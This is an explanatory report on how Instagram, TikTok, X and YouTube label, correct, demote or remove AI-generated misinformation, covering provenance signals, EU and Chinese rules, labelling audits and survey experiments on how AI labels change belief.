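# How platforms respond to machine-generated misinformation: labels, Community Notes, removal and account suspension

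## Machine-generated misinformation and the actions open to platforms

Machine-generated misinformation is false or misleading text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces new media on request, such as a chatbot that writes a news story or an image generator that turns a sentence into a realistic picture. Its best-known product is the deepfake, a generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) cites two early cases from 2023. A picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket fooled thousands of people, and a fake recording in which the British politician Keir Starmer seemed to abuse his staff drew 1.5 million views.

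Social media companies such as Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube can respond to machine-generated misinformation in several ways, from putting a small notice beside a post to closing the account that shared it. They are now under legal pressure to respond. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* that since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms can take against risks to elections, public health and other areas.

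### Origin and truth

Any such response has to deal with two separate questions. Did AI make this? Is it false? The answers combine in four ways.

- **AI-made and false.** Early in 2026 an AI-generated news report featuring a prominent Czech cardiologist spread on Facebook. Čejková (2026), a media researcher at Masaryk University, describes it as fabricated health disinformation.
- **AI-made and true.** A weather service has a synthetic presenter read out a correct forecast.
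- **Genuine and false.** Someone reposts a real photograph of an old flood and dates it to yesterday.
- **Genuine and true.** The American news channel MSNBC showed real footage of an October "No Kings" protest. A Community Note, which is a short correction that users of X write and rate, disputed the footage, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The note was wrong, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and screenshots of it had circulated before raters finished judging it.

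Plenty of generated content fits none of these because it is a joke and makes no factual claim. Corsi and colleagues list an image of an imaginary Netflix-themed restaurant, which drew 69 million views, among the most viewed AI images of 2023.

In the largest group, the media is genuine but the claim about it is false. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 150,000 pairs of X posts and notes disputing their images or videos. Authentic media in a misleading context made up 60.2% of the image cases and 75.6% of the video cases. AI-generated media made up 16.3% and 12.8%, and conventional editing made up most of the rest. A platform that perfectly identified AI-generated images would still miss more than four-fifths of the misleading images in that collection. It would also flag harmless AI-generated media, such as the weather presenter.

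Labels divide the same way. A process label states how content was made ("AI-generated"), while a harm label warns that it may mislead or is false. European law mixes the two. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, which Rijsbosch and colleagues analyse, realistic synthetic media counts as a deepfake if it falsely appears authentic (in where it came from) or truthful (in what it claims), whatever the creator's intent. On that reading, the synthetic presenter could be a deepfake even though the forecast is accurate.

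### How common it is, and how it differs

Nobody has a count of AI-made posts or of the false ones among them. *Measured from the feed* (2026) uses AI companies' own figures to estimate that about 6.2 billion videos are generated a year, more than half of them with one product, Grok Imagine. Many of these videos never reach a public feed, and most of those that do are presumably harmless.

Better evidence on misinformation comes from X, which publishes its Community Notes. The most detailed study is by Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They took every post from January 2023 to January 2025 that had a note calling it misleading and whose note had won a "helpful" rating, 91,452 posts in all. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then read each note and judged whether it referred to AI-generated content. It picked out 4,577 posts, or 5.0%.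 (A later revision of the paper counts 6,024 among 82,076, about 7.3%.)

The 5% figure is uncertain. Three research assistants checked 400 of the posts and saw AI content in 75% of those the model had marked as AI-made, and in 22% of those it had not. If those judgements were right, the true share would be close to a quarter of the whole sample. But the assistants' agreement with one another was only fair (0.32, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), so they may often have been guessing.

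The share of noted posts that contain AI media has probably grown. Corsi and colleagues put it at around 0.2% in mid-2023, using a keyword search that surely missed some. The figures from Chrysidis and colleagues, which run to January 2026, are far higher, but they cover only notes about images and videos. In their data, AI-generated media increases steadily, and fastest in video.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs then compared AI-made posts with other misleading ones, and the differences are lopsided.

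In a subsample of 3,000 posts, half of them AI-made, the language model classified 30.4% of the AI posts as entertainment, compared with 16.6% of the others. It classified fewer of the AI posts as health-related (2.3% compared with 9.4%). The AI posts were also more often positive in tone (24% compared with 16%).

**Source accounts.** The paper reports that AI-made misinformation tends to come from smaller accounts, but the accounts that posted it averaged 950,660 followers, against 585,671 for the rest. Both may be true, since a few very large accounts can raise an average, but the claim about small accounts needs care. Accounts that posted AI-made misinformation also had fewer flagged posts each, 1.55 against 2.78. This seems inconsistent with the idea of accounts producing fakes in bulk, although a bulk account whose posts few people see would seldom attract a note.

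**Virality.** After adjusting for media type, follower numbers, account age, verification and month, the AI posts received about 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more views. Chrysidis and colleagues similarly found that AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among each month's most popular 1% of posts as among noted posts generally, and AI-made videos 1.25 times as common. People mostly liked these posts rather than arguing in the replies. Both studies are observational, so neither can show whether AI itself caused the extra spread.

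**Believability.** AI posts and the others received similar ratings. The model rated 45% of AI posts and 42% of the others as highly believable, and 32% and 30% as hardly believable. No human readers rated the posts, and the prompt had told the model that every post was misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which participants mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time, and another in which listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Neither result shows whether people believed the content.

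The main limitation is that the sample includes only posts that users flagged and whose notes other users found helpful. It therefore omits fakes that convinced everyone and fakes that nobody disputed. The 5% is the AI-made share of successfully corrected posts on X, not of all posts or all misinformation on the platform.

Rijsbosch and colleagues avoided the flagging problem by searching Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They drew 400 posts from the results and found 43 deepfakes (11%), only a third of which carried a platform's AI label. Their sample is also skewed, because they chose the keywords for risk. They judged whether a post could pass as real and did not check its claims.

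### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user makes a twenty-second video of a real bridge, which is still standing, falling into a river. She posts it with the caption "Collapsed this morning".

When she uploads the video, the platform offers her a switch for declaring that she used AI, which is called self-disclosure. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require this disclosure for realistic video like hers, while X makes it optional. She leaves the switch off.

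*Signal.* Software checks the file for a provenance signal, which is machine-readable evidence of origin such as signed metadata or an invisible watermark. The uploader's video generator may have added one, but she may have removed it. If the software finds no signal, a classifier (a program trained to tell generated media from genuine) may score the file, a viewer may report the post, or a volunteer may start writing a Community Note.

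*Decision.* A watermark establishes the video's origin but gives no information about the bridge. To establish that the caption is false, a staff member, an outside fact-checker or the volunteer has to look at a traffic camera or call the local council.

The watermark alone is enough for an AI label. Before taking harsher action, the platform will usually want to know that the post breaks a rule, such as one against misleading people about emergencies.

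In the EU, a company that removes a user's content or restricts access to it must give that user a "statement of reasons", and online platforms must also send a copy to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The rule, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also covers demotion, stopped payments and closed accounts. It exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a spam network may receive no explanation.

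In the EU, Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act let users appeal to the platform itself and settle disputes out of court. Elsewhere, users depend on the company's own rules, which can be limited. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, read the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025 and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeal for human-made work mislabelled as AI. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove some automatic labels themselves.

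### The actions, from mildest to most severe

| Action | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | A notice appears with the post | The creator, by self-disclosure, or software |
| Community Note | A correction appears under the post | Other users, who write and rate it |
| Reduced reach | The post stays up, but the platform recommends it less | Software, under rules that staff set |
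| Removal | The post disappears | Software or staff, sometimes after a user's report |
| Loss of revenue | The account stays but stops earning | Staff or software, under the platform's payment rules |
| Suspension or termination | The owner loses the account for a time or for good | Staff or software, often after repeated violations |

The ranking is rough. A professional video-maker may mind losing a month's income far more than losing one post, and someone who runs two hundred automated accounts will barely notice the suspension of one.

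Platforms differ in whether they act on content because it is deceptive or because AI made it. In the policies that Gao and colleagues studied, 27 of the 40 platforms addressed AI content explicitly. Twenty-five of them applied their existing rules to it, so a deceptive post can be removed whether a person or a machine made it. Eighteen had rules or systems for disclosure and labels, and six limited what AI content can earn. Only five restricted content for being AI-generated. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the review site Yelp ban it, and the publishing site Medium leaves fully AI-written articles out of its recommendations. These restrictions apply even when the content is accurate.

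Platforms report removing or demoting posts tagged as synthetic media far more often than labelling them. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined the EU database's entries for "synthetic media" from September 2023 to April 2026. Platforms had reported about 129.8 million removals, 19.1 million demotions and 1.4 million labels, and in 98% of cases they had acted on their own initiative rather than on a complaint. Posts with this tag were not necessarily removed because they were synthetic. Facebook and Instagram supplied nearly all of the entries, and platforms may apply many labels without reporting them.

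### When the flag is wrong

Software that acts on millions of posts will sometimes act on the wrong ones. A false positive is genuine content, or a genuine account, that a platform wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that the platform flagged correctly. If a platform flags ten posts as AI-made and people made two of them, those two are false positives and its precision is 80%.

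Whether a flag is an error depends on what it is meant to identify. It is correct to label the synthetic weather presenter "AI-generated" but would be a mistake to label it "false information".

Chrysidis and colleagues measured these errors for six AI systems on some 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half genuine. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the most precise, and 79% of the images it flagged were AI-generated, but it also flagged 15% of the genuine images and missed 45% of the generated ones. Its precision would be lower on an ordinary feed, where genuine pictures outnumber generated ones. All the genuine images in the test were real photographs from misleading posts, so a detector that correctly identified them as real still left those posts unflagged.

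## How posts come to carry an AI label

The detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested could use only the pixels. A platform can start with easier evidence of a post's origin, either the uploader's own declaration or a provenance signal in the file. Its fallback is a classifier that guesses from the content. All three methods lead to a process label.

### Asking the uploader

Creators uploading a video to YouTube choose Yes or No under a setting called "AI use", and choosing Yes adds a label to the video. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires a Yes when AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, produces a realistic scene that never happened, or generates music that is the main focus of the video.

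Whether YouTube creators must disclose their use of AI depends mostly on how realistic the content is. They don't have to disclose a video of someone riding a unicorn, a beauty filter, a script written by a chatbot or narration in a clone of their own voice. Some cases are less clear. A creator may use AI to generate the moving backdrop behind a car without disclosing it, but must disclose AI footage of a surfer in Maui in a travel advertisement. In these cases, YouTube considers whether the edit could mislead viewers about what happened.

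TikTok requires a label on realistic-looking scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited, which can be either its own label or a clear caption, watermark or sticker. TikTok (2024) reported that more than 37 million creators had used its labelling tool since the previous autumn. X makes labelling optional but bans some kinds of deceptive synthetic media.

Instagram changed its rule on AI labels on 2 December 2026. Until then, it required labels on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but Meta's help page expressly exempted images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Instagram and Facebook now also require labels on realistic images and limit the reach of posts that lack required labels. Cartoonish content and lightly edited photographs remain exempt. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content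 labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the change as stricter enforcement of an existing rule that covered all AI content, but Meta's help page contradicts this.

Instagram also has labels for whole accounts. Creators could already choose an "AI creator" label, and a newer label is for profiles built around an AI-generated person. According to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, someone who only uses AI tools in their work does not need the newer label.

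All of this depends on the uploader's honesty, and a person who wants viewers to believe that a bridge has collapsed has reason to tap No. The Oversight Board (2026), the independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded in May that Meta relied too much on self-disclosure and on escalated review, which seldom happens. The Board was also concerned with Meta's "High Risk" AI label, for output that could deceive people on important matters. That label falls between a process label and a harm label, and self-disclosure is especially unlikely to trigger it because the uploader would have to volunteer that the post is dangerous.

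### What the AI tool writes into the file

AI tools leave machine-readable evidence of origin in three main forms, and they differ in how easily they disappear.

**A plain metadata tag** is a line of text stored in an image file, like the date and camera model in an ordinary photograph. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the tag "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in an image from Meta AI. Anyone can read such a tag with free software, and can also delete it or add a false one.

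**C2PA metadata**, also called Content Credentials, adds a signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains the standard. When the tool creates a video, it writes a short record of what made the file, computes a fingerprint (a number that changes if the content changes), and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The platform's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If both match, the platform knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. The signature protects against forgery, but anyone can still delete the record or take a screenshot, which doesn't carry it, and the result is an ordinary file.

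**An invisible watermark** is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID changes pixel values slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is spread through the picture, it can survive compression and moderate editing that would wipe out metadata. However, a platform can't find the watermark without the right detector. Google lets the public check for SynthID through its Gemini app, according to PPC Land's *YouTube shifts generative AI labels to spots viewers will actually see*. TikTok uses its own watermark, which only TikTok can read.

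A platform may act on these signals only in narrow cases. YouTube carries a C2PA disclosure forward only if it follows version 2.1 or later of the standard and indicates that AI made the entire video. The label may then name the signer, for example "Info from OpenAI". A minute of real footage with five AI-generated seconds spliced in might have valid credentials and still not qualify.

The signals also tend to disappear on the platforms themselves. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original signals were gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloaded files, though YouTube did so for some. If someone saves an Instagram video and posts it on X, X may therefore receive a file with no readable record of its origin, even though the generator marked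 it properly. TikTok (2025) said it added the watermark because labels are lost when people edit a video or re-upload it elsewhere.

### Guessing from the content

If the uploader leaves the disclosure switch off and the file carries no signal of AI origin, the platform can only examine the content itself. A classifier produces a score, so the platform has to choose how high a score justifies a label.

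YouTube began using an automatic system to detect AI use in videos in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, YouTube adds a label if the system detects "significant photorealistic AI use" and the creator has not specified whether they used AI. YouTube has not explained what the system looks for. The creator gets a notification and in most cases can remove the label by answering No to the AI question. Creators cannot remove labels from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools, videos whose C2PA metadata shows AI generation, or videos that staff have reviewed.

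This arrangement makes sense for an honest film-maker whose footage the classifier has wrongly labelled. It is less useful against the bridge video, because its uploader can remove the label just as easily. YouTube can remove content or cut off earnings when creators consistently fail to disclose, but that is little deterrent to someone who posts one fake from a throwaway account.

The other platforms are vaguer about how they detect AI content. TikTok mentions "our own detection models" without describing them. Some Instagram posts carry the words "Likely made with AI" in their description, which suggests that a classifier applied the label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram's data separates classifier labels from creators' own. Since December, when Instagram detects a post as undisclosed AI, its creator can disclose it or request a review.

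X was already labelling some posts automatically. On 10 November 2026, its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed a new kind of label at a conference in New York. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that these labels explain why the system flagged a post. A creator who can see the reason can dispute it, and X can use the disputes to train the detector. That could work well if X checks the disputes, but otherwise people who post fakes can also influence the training.

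The table gives the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Platform | What creators must label | What triggers an automatic label | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Meta's AI tools, industry-standard signals, other detection it does not describe | On the post, or for some content only in the description |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that AI made or significantly edited | TikTok's AI effects, C2PA metadata, its own detection models | On the post |
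| X | Nothing | Not disclosed | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic AI content, and AI music that is the main focus | YouTube's AI tools, C2PA metadata, an internal detector | On or just below the video, or only in the description if the content is unrealistic or slightly altered |

### Seventeen files on four platforms

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well automatic labelling works when nobody interferes with the file. They asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools produced only one of the two, which left 17 files. Fifteen contained machine-readable signals, while the two from Luma had only a visible watermark. The researchers posted the files from an empty account, without declaring AI use, and looked for labels 24 hours later.

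The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table shows labelled uploads out of the total for each tool. YouTube received only videos.

| AI tool | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
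| Adobe | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 |
| **All** | **14 of 17** | **10 of 17** | **7 of 17** | **5 of 8** | **36 of 59** |

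Excluding Luma, the platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads (about 65%) that contained a machine-readable signal. The oddest misses were OpenAI's image and video. Both had C2PA metadata, which TikTok and YouTube say they read, yet TikTok labelled neither file and YouTube did not label the video. YouTube also missed Grok's video, which had C2PA metadata too. YouTube's requirement for C2PA version 2.1 or later may explain its misses, but Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test this.

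YouTube labelled the Luma video and Instagram labelled the Luma image, though neither file contained a machine-readable marker. Either a classifier recognised them or software detected the visible watermark. These two labels are the best sign in the test that some platforms can detect AI-generated content without metadata.

The experiment used one account, one prompt and one or two files per tool, so a single changed result would move a platform's score by 6 points, or 12 on YouTube. The conditions were also close to a best case for the platforms, because nobody had cropped the files, recorded them off a screen or stripped their metadata, and someone determined to deceive would do at least one of these.

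### Labels in the feed

The same team found the 43 deepfakes in a larger study of what people post. In late August 2026 they searched the four platforms from new accounts, using 20 keywords. Fifteen concerned subjects where the EU sees public risks, such as "war", "police", "migrants" and "climate", and the other five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They removed duplicates, posts with several images and posts from before late August 2023, which left 10,722 posts.

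Labels appeared on 34% of the Instagram posts, 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. Among posts from the risk keywords alone, the rates were 19%, 11%, 5% and 1%. These rates do not measure how well the platforms label AI content, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-made. A platform could have a low rate because it misses AI content or because it has less of it. On Instagram, 40% of the labels appeared only in the post's description, where a person scrolling past would not see them.

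To find the missing denominator, three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts, 125 from each platform. They judged 177 to be at least partly generated or manipulated, and 75 to be deepfakes under their reading of EU guidance. The headline figure of 33% covers only the 43 deepfakes found through risk keywords, 14 of which carried an AI label.

The 33% reported by Rijsbosch and colleagues counts any label in the platform's own format, whether the platform or the creator added it. Their abstract describes these 14 labels as "platform-applied", but they explain in the methods section that the labels they measured include ones applied by creators, and that they could not reliably tell the two apart on X and YouTube. The share of deepfakes that platforms detected on their own is therefore probably lower than 33%. In the full dataset, creators had added 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37%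 on TikTok.

The abstract also gives a median of 160,000 views. This figure covers the 59 deepfakes with a view count, labelled and unlabelled, from both sets of keywords, so it does not show how many views the unlabelled ones got. The mean was 8 million, so a few posts must have had far more views than the rest. Because the researchers collected posts that the platforms were actively recommending, the typical deepfake on these platforms almost certainly gets far fewer than 160,000 views.

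The 33% is a rough estimate. Even if the 43 deepfakes were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, and the rates for individual platforms are each based on only a handful of posts. Before the researchers discussed their differences, pairs of coders agreed on whether a post was a deepfake only 84% of the time, which is moderate-to-substantial agreement after correcting for chance.

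The three experienced reviewers classified a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had marked "unclear" or "no signs" carried an AI label. The platform may have had evidence the reviewers could not see, or it may have labelled genuine footage by mistake. The reviewers had no way to tell which, and the same doubt applies to any audit that uses human judgement to grade a detector.

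A much higher share of the generated content was labelled among posts from the AI keywords, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption also turn on the AI label. Labels were rarest where deception matters most, as one would expect if labelling still depends on the uploader's cooperation.

### Earlier audits

Labelling seems to have improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise several earlier studies, including two by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms. In June 2025, AI Forensics found AI content in about a quarter of the top search results for ordinary hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. About half of that content had a label on TikTok and less than a quarter on Instagram, even counting AI hashtags in captions as labels. In August 2025, it studied TikTok accounts that use AI agents to produce their posts. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and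 disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran an upload test more like the September one. It used content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models, and found that YouTube labelled roughly half of it, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 14%. Among files from the same three companies in the September test, Instagram labelled all five, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. The small sample alone can't explain Instagram's rise, but the two tests may have used different models and kinds of file. YouTube showed no improvement, though two uploads are hardly enough to detect one.

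In the feed data, YouTube's AI labels became much more common on posts uploaded from July 2026 onward. The May detector may explain the increase, but so might more AI uploads or creators disclosing AI use more honestly.

### What the law requires

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Marking deepfakes is only one of the possible steps, so a platform can argue that it has reduced the risk by other means. Article 35 also mentions giving users an easy way to indicate such content, which is what the self-disclosure switch does. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines go further and recommend clear labels that stay attached when people share a post again. Stripping provenance signals from uploads works against that recommendation.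 Neither the law nor the guidelines specify how a platform should handle mislabelled content.

Article 50 of the AI Act applies earlier in the chain. It requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that visibly. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The September upload test therefore fell inside the grace period, and a repeat in 2027 might find more files with signals for platforms to read. The duty to disclose has a large gap, because it exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. If the woman with the bridge video is a private person posting for her own amusement, only the platform's rules require her to disclose that she used AI.

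China places the duty on platforms directly. Under its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, a platform must check uploaded files for a hidden AI tag and show a notice if it finds one. If there is no tag but the uploader declares AI use, the notice describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no tag or declaration but the platform's software finds traces of generation, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Files with the hidden tag also reach platforms outside China. In the September test, the Kling and HappyHorse files carried a tag beginning "AIGC", which appears to be the Chinese format. Instagram labelled the HappyHorse video but neither Kling file, and X labelled none of them.

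## What AI labels do to belief

A label helps against misinformation only if it changes what viewers believe or do. Researchers have tested this mainly in online survey experiments, where they show people posts like those in a real feed, randomly choose who sees a label, and compare the two groups' answers.

Most studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If a label lowers belief by 0.2 SD, the average person who sees it is more sceptical than about 58% of those who don't. Most effects on belief are around this size.

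### "AI-generated" or "misleading"?

Platforms mostly use process labels, but they could use harm labels instead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a pair of experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, did an unrelated task to take their minds off it, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

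The first experiment (3,223 people, 14 posts) tested labels modelled on real ones. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. "Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-generated", meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The difference between "False" and "AI-generated" was not significant.

Those labels differed in several ways at once, so the researchers built the labels for the second experiment (4,356 people, 29 posts) from two parts. One part described how the image was made, as either "generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered". The other warned that the image "could mislead people". Some participants saw one part, some saw both and some saw no label.

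On average, the AI wording lowered belief by 0.18 SD, the "altered" wording by 0.12 SD and the warning by 0.14 SD. The strongest label combined the AI wording with the warning and lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

Even so, the combined label had less effect than its two parts added together. The published averages imply that the AI wording alone lowers belief by about 0.23 SD and the warning alone by about 0.21, for a sum of 0.44. Chance could explain the shortfall, but the pattern is clearer in participants' ratings of the image's credibility, which the AI wording alone lowered by about 0.33 and the combined label by only 0.38.

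Many viewers probably learn little more from a label that reads "could mislead people" than from one that reads "AI-generated", because they already take "AI-generated" to mean "fake". Participants said that even the plain AI label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true, although it gives no information about that.

The AI label had much less effect on what people said they would do. It lowered how likely they said they were to share a post by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced intended sharing, liking and interest in finding out more. In the second, the effects on engagement tended to be smaller, and chance could explain many of them. People also share things because they are funny or striking, and a good deal of AI-made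 misinformation on X is entertainment. A platform that wants fewer people to share the video of the collapsing bridge can't rely on an "AI-generated" label.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. On a real platform, AI labels also appear on accurate posts.

### When the claim is true

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed news posts to 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the EU, and asked whether each claim was true. The posts had equal numbers of true and false claims, and of AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image. In a third, the mislabelling group, some AI images had no label and some human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

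The researchers had considered three possible effects of labels. People might think harder about every post, think harder only about the labelled ones, or use the label as a shortcut, treating "AI-generated" as "false" and no label as "true". The results mostly fit the third possibility. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Post | Participants' accuracy when labels were in use |
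|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Higher |
| True claim, AI image | Lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Lower |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

The benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. They were already suspicious of most of these posts, so there was little room for improvement.

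Labels also slightly reduced participants' overall ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a measure where zero means guessing, the unlabelled group scored 0.47 and the labelled groups 0.41. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm, but stronger evidence that they do not improve this ability.

The result for true claims with AI images needs some caution because the researchers could not find enough real posts of this kind. Instead, they took fake posts and rewrote the captions to make them accurate. A reader might wonder why an accurate news story needs a realistic AI picture. Platforms would more often label a joke or an illustration.

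People in the mislabelling group also followed the labels, whether or not they were correct. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that where labels are in use, people are more likely to believe a false claim if the platform has failed to label the AI image that accompanies it.

Participants were also poor judges of whether the labels were reliable. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, almost as many as in the mislabelling group (72%). About half of each group thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled as AI-made. The researchers acknowledge that the question was leading, but users cannot allow for labelling errors that they fail to spot. Most participants expected even rare mistakes to make people lose trust in a labelling system, but three-quarters still wanted to see the labels on real platforms.

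Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that an AI label lowered ratings of accurate text posts and raised ratings of false ones. They asked 433 people in China to rate eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Accurate posts scored about 0.2 points lower with the notice on a five-point scale.

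The researchers suggest that AI labels make false statements that sound factual more credible because readers see AI as objective, but make careful explanations less credible because readers also see it as cold. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in Western countries. The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts more among participants who disliked AI than among others. On one of the two topics, it also raised the credibility of false posts less for that group.

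A simpler explanation is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certain readers would rate both kinds closer to the middle of the scale, as they did. The study used only eight posts, and no other study has found the same reversal, so it would be unwise to conclude that AI labels generally make falsehoods more convincing.

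### The implied authenticity effect

A label may also change how people see the posts around it. If some images in a feed carry an "AI-generated" label, a viewer may assume that the platform has checked the others and found them genuine. The resulting rise in belief in unlabelled content is called the implied authenticity effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect from fact-check warnings on headlines, which they called the implied truth effect.

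Wittenberg and colleagues raised the possibility but could not test it, because each of their participants saw only one post. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed twelve Instagram-style posts to each of 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Six posts had AI-generated or AI-altered images and six had genuine news photographs. One group saw no labels, one saw "AI-generated" labels and one saw "Misleading" labels. In both groups with labels, only three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled, because labelling on real feeds is also incomplete. Participants said whether the event in each picture had taken place.

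The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the image by 9.1 points (0.27 SD) on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely), and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 9.3 points. These similar effects do not show that process and harm labels work equally well in general, because the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, effectively making it a combined label.

Belief in unlabelled images was 1.9 points (0.057 SD) higher in groups that saw labels on other images, about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect. The data are consistent with an increase of 0.6 to 3.1 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

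More trust in unlabelled images is a welcome side effect of labelling if the images are genuine photographs, but a harmful one if they are AI images that the platform missed. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that trust rose by 2.4 points for genuine photographs and 1.1 points for missed AI images. The 1.1-point rise could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two figures. The researchers warn that the experiment was too small to settle which images benefited.

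Other evidence is mixed on whether labels affect belief in unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images when labels were in use. Altay and Gilardi had earlier tested AI labels on news headlines and found no effect on belief in unlabelled ones. One possible reason for the difference is that people expect a platform to catch fake pictures but not to vet every sentence.

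### A feed with gaps

Suppose a platform labels three of the ten false AI images in a feed and misses the other seven. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a similar labelling rate for deepfakes on risky subjects.

In the German estimates, each label lowers belief in its own image by 9.1 points, a total reduction of 27.3 for the three labeled images. Those labels also raise belief in each of the seven missed images by 1.9 points, a total increase of 13.3. The net reduction across the ten images is 14.0 points, so the increase for the missed images cancels about half of the benefit.

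| False AI images labelled, out of ten | Belief removed by labels | Belief added to missed images | Net change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.5 | 9.5 | −36.0 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 13.3 | −14.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 17.1 | +8.0 |

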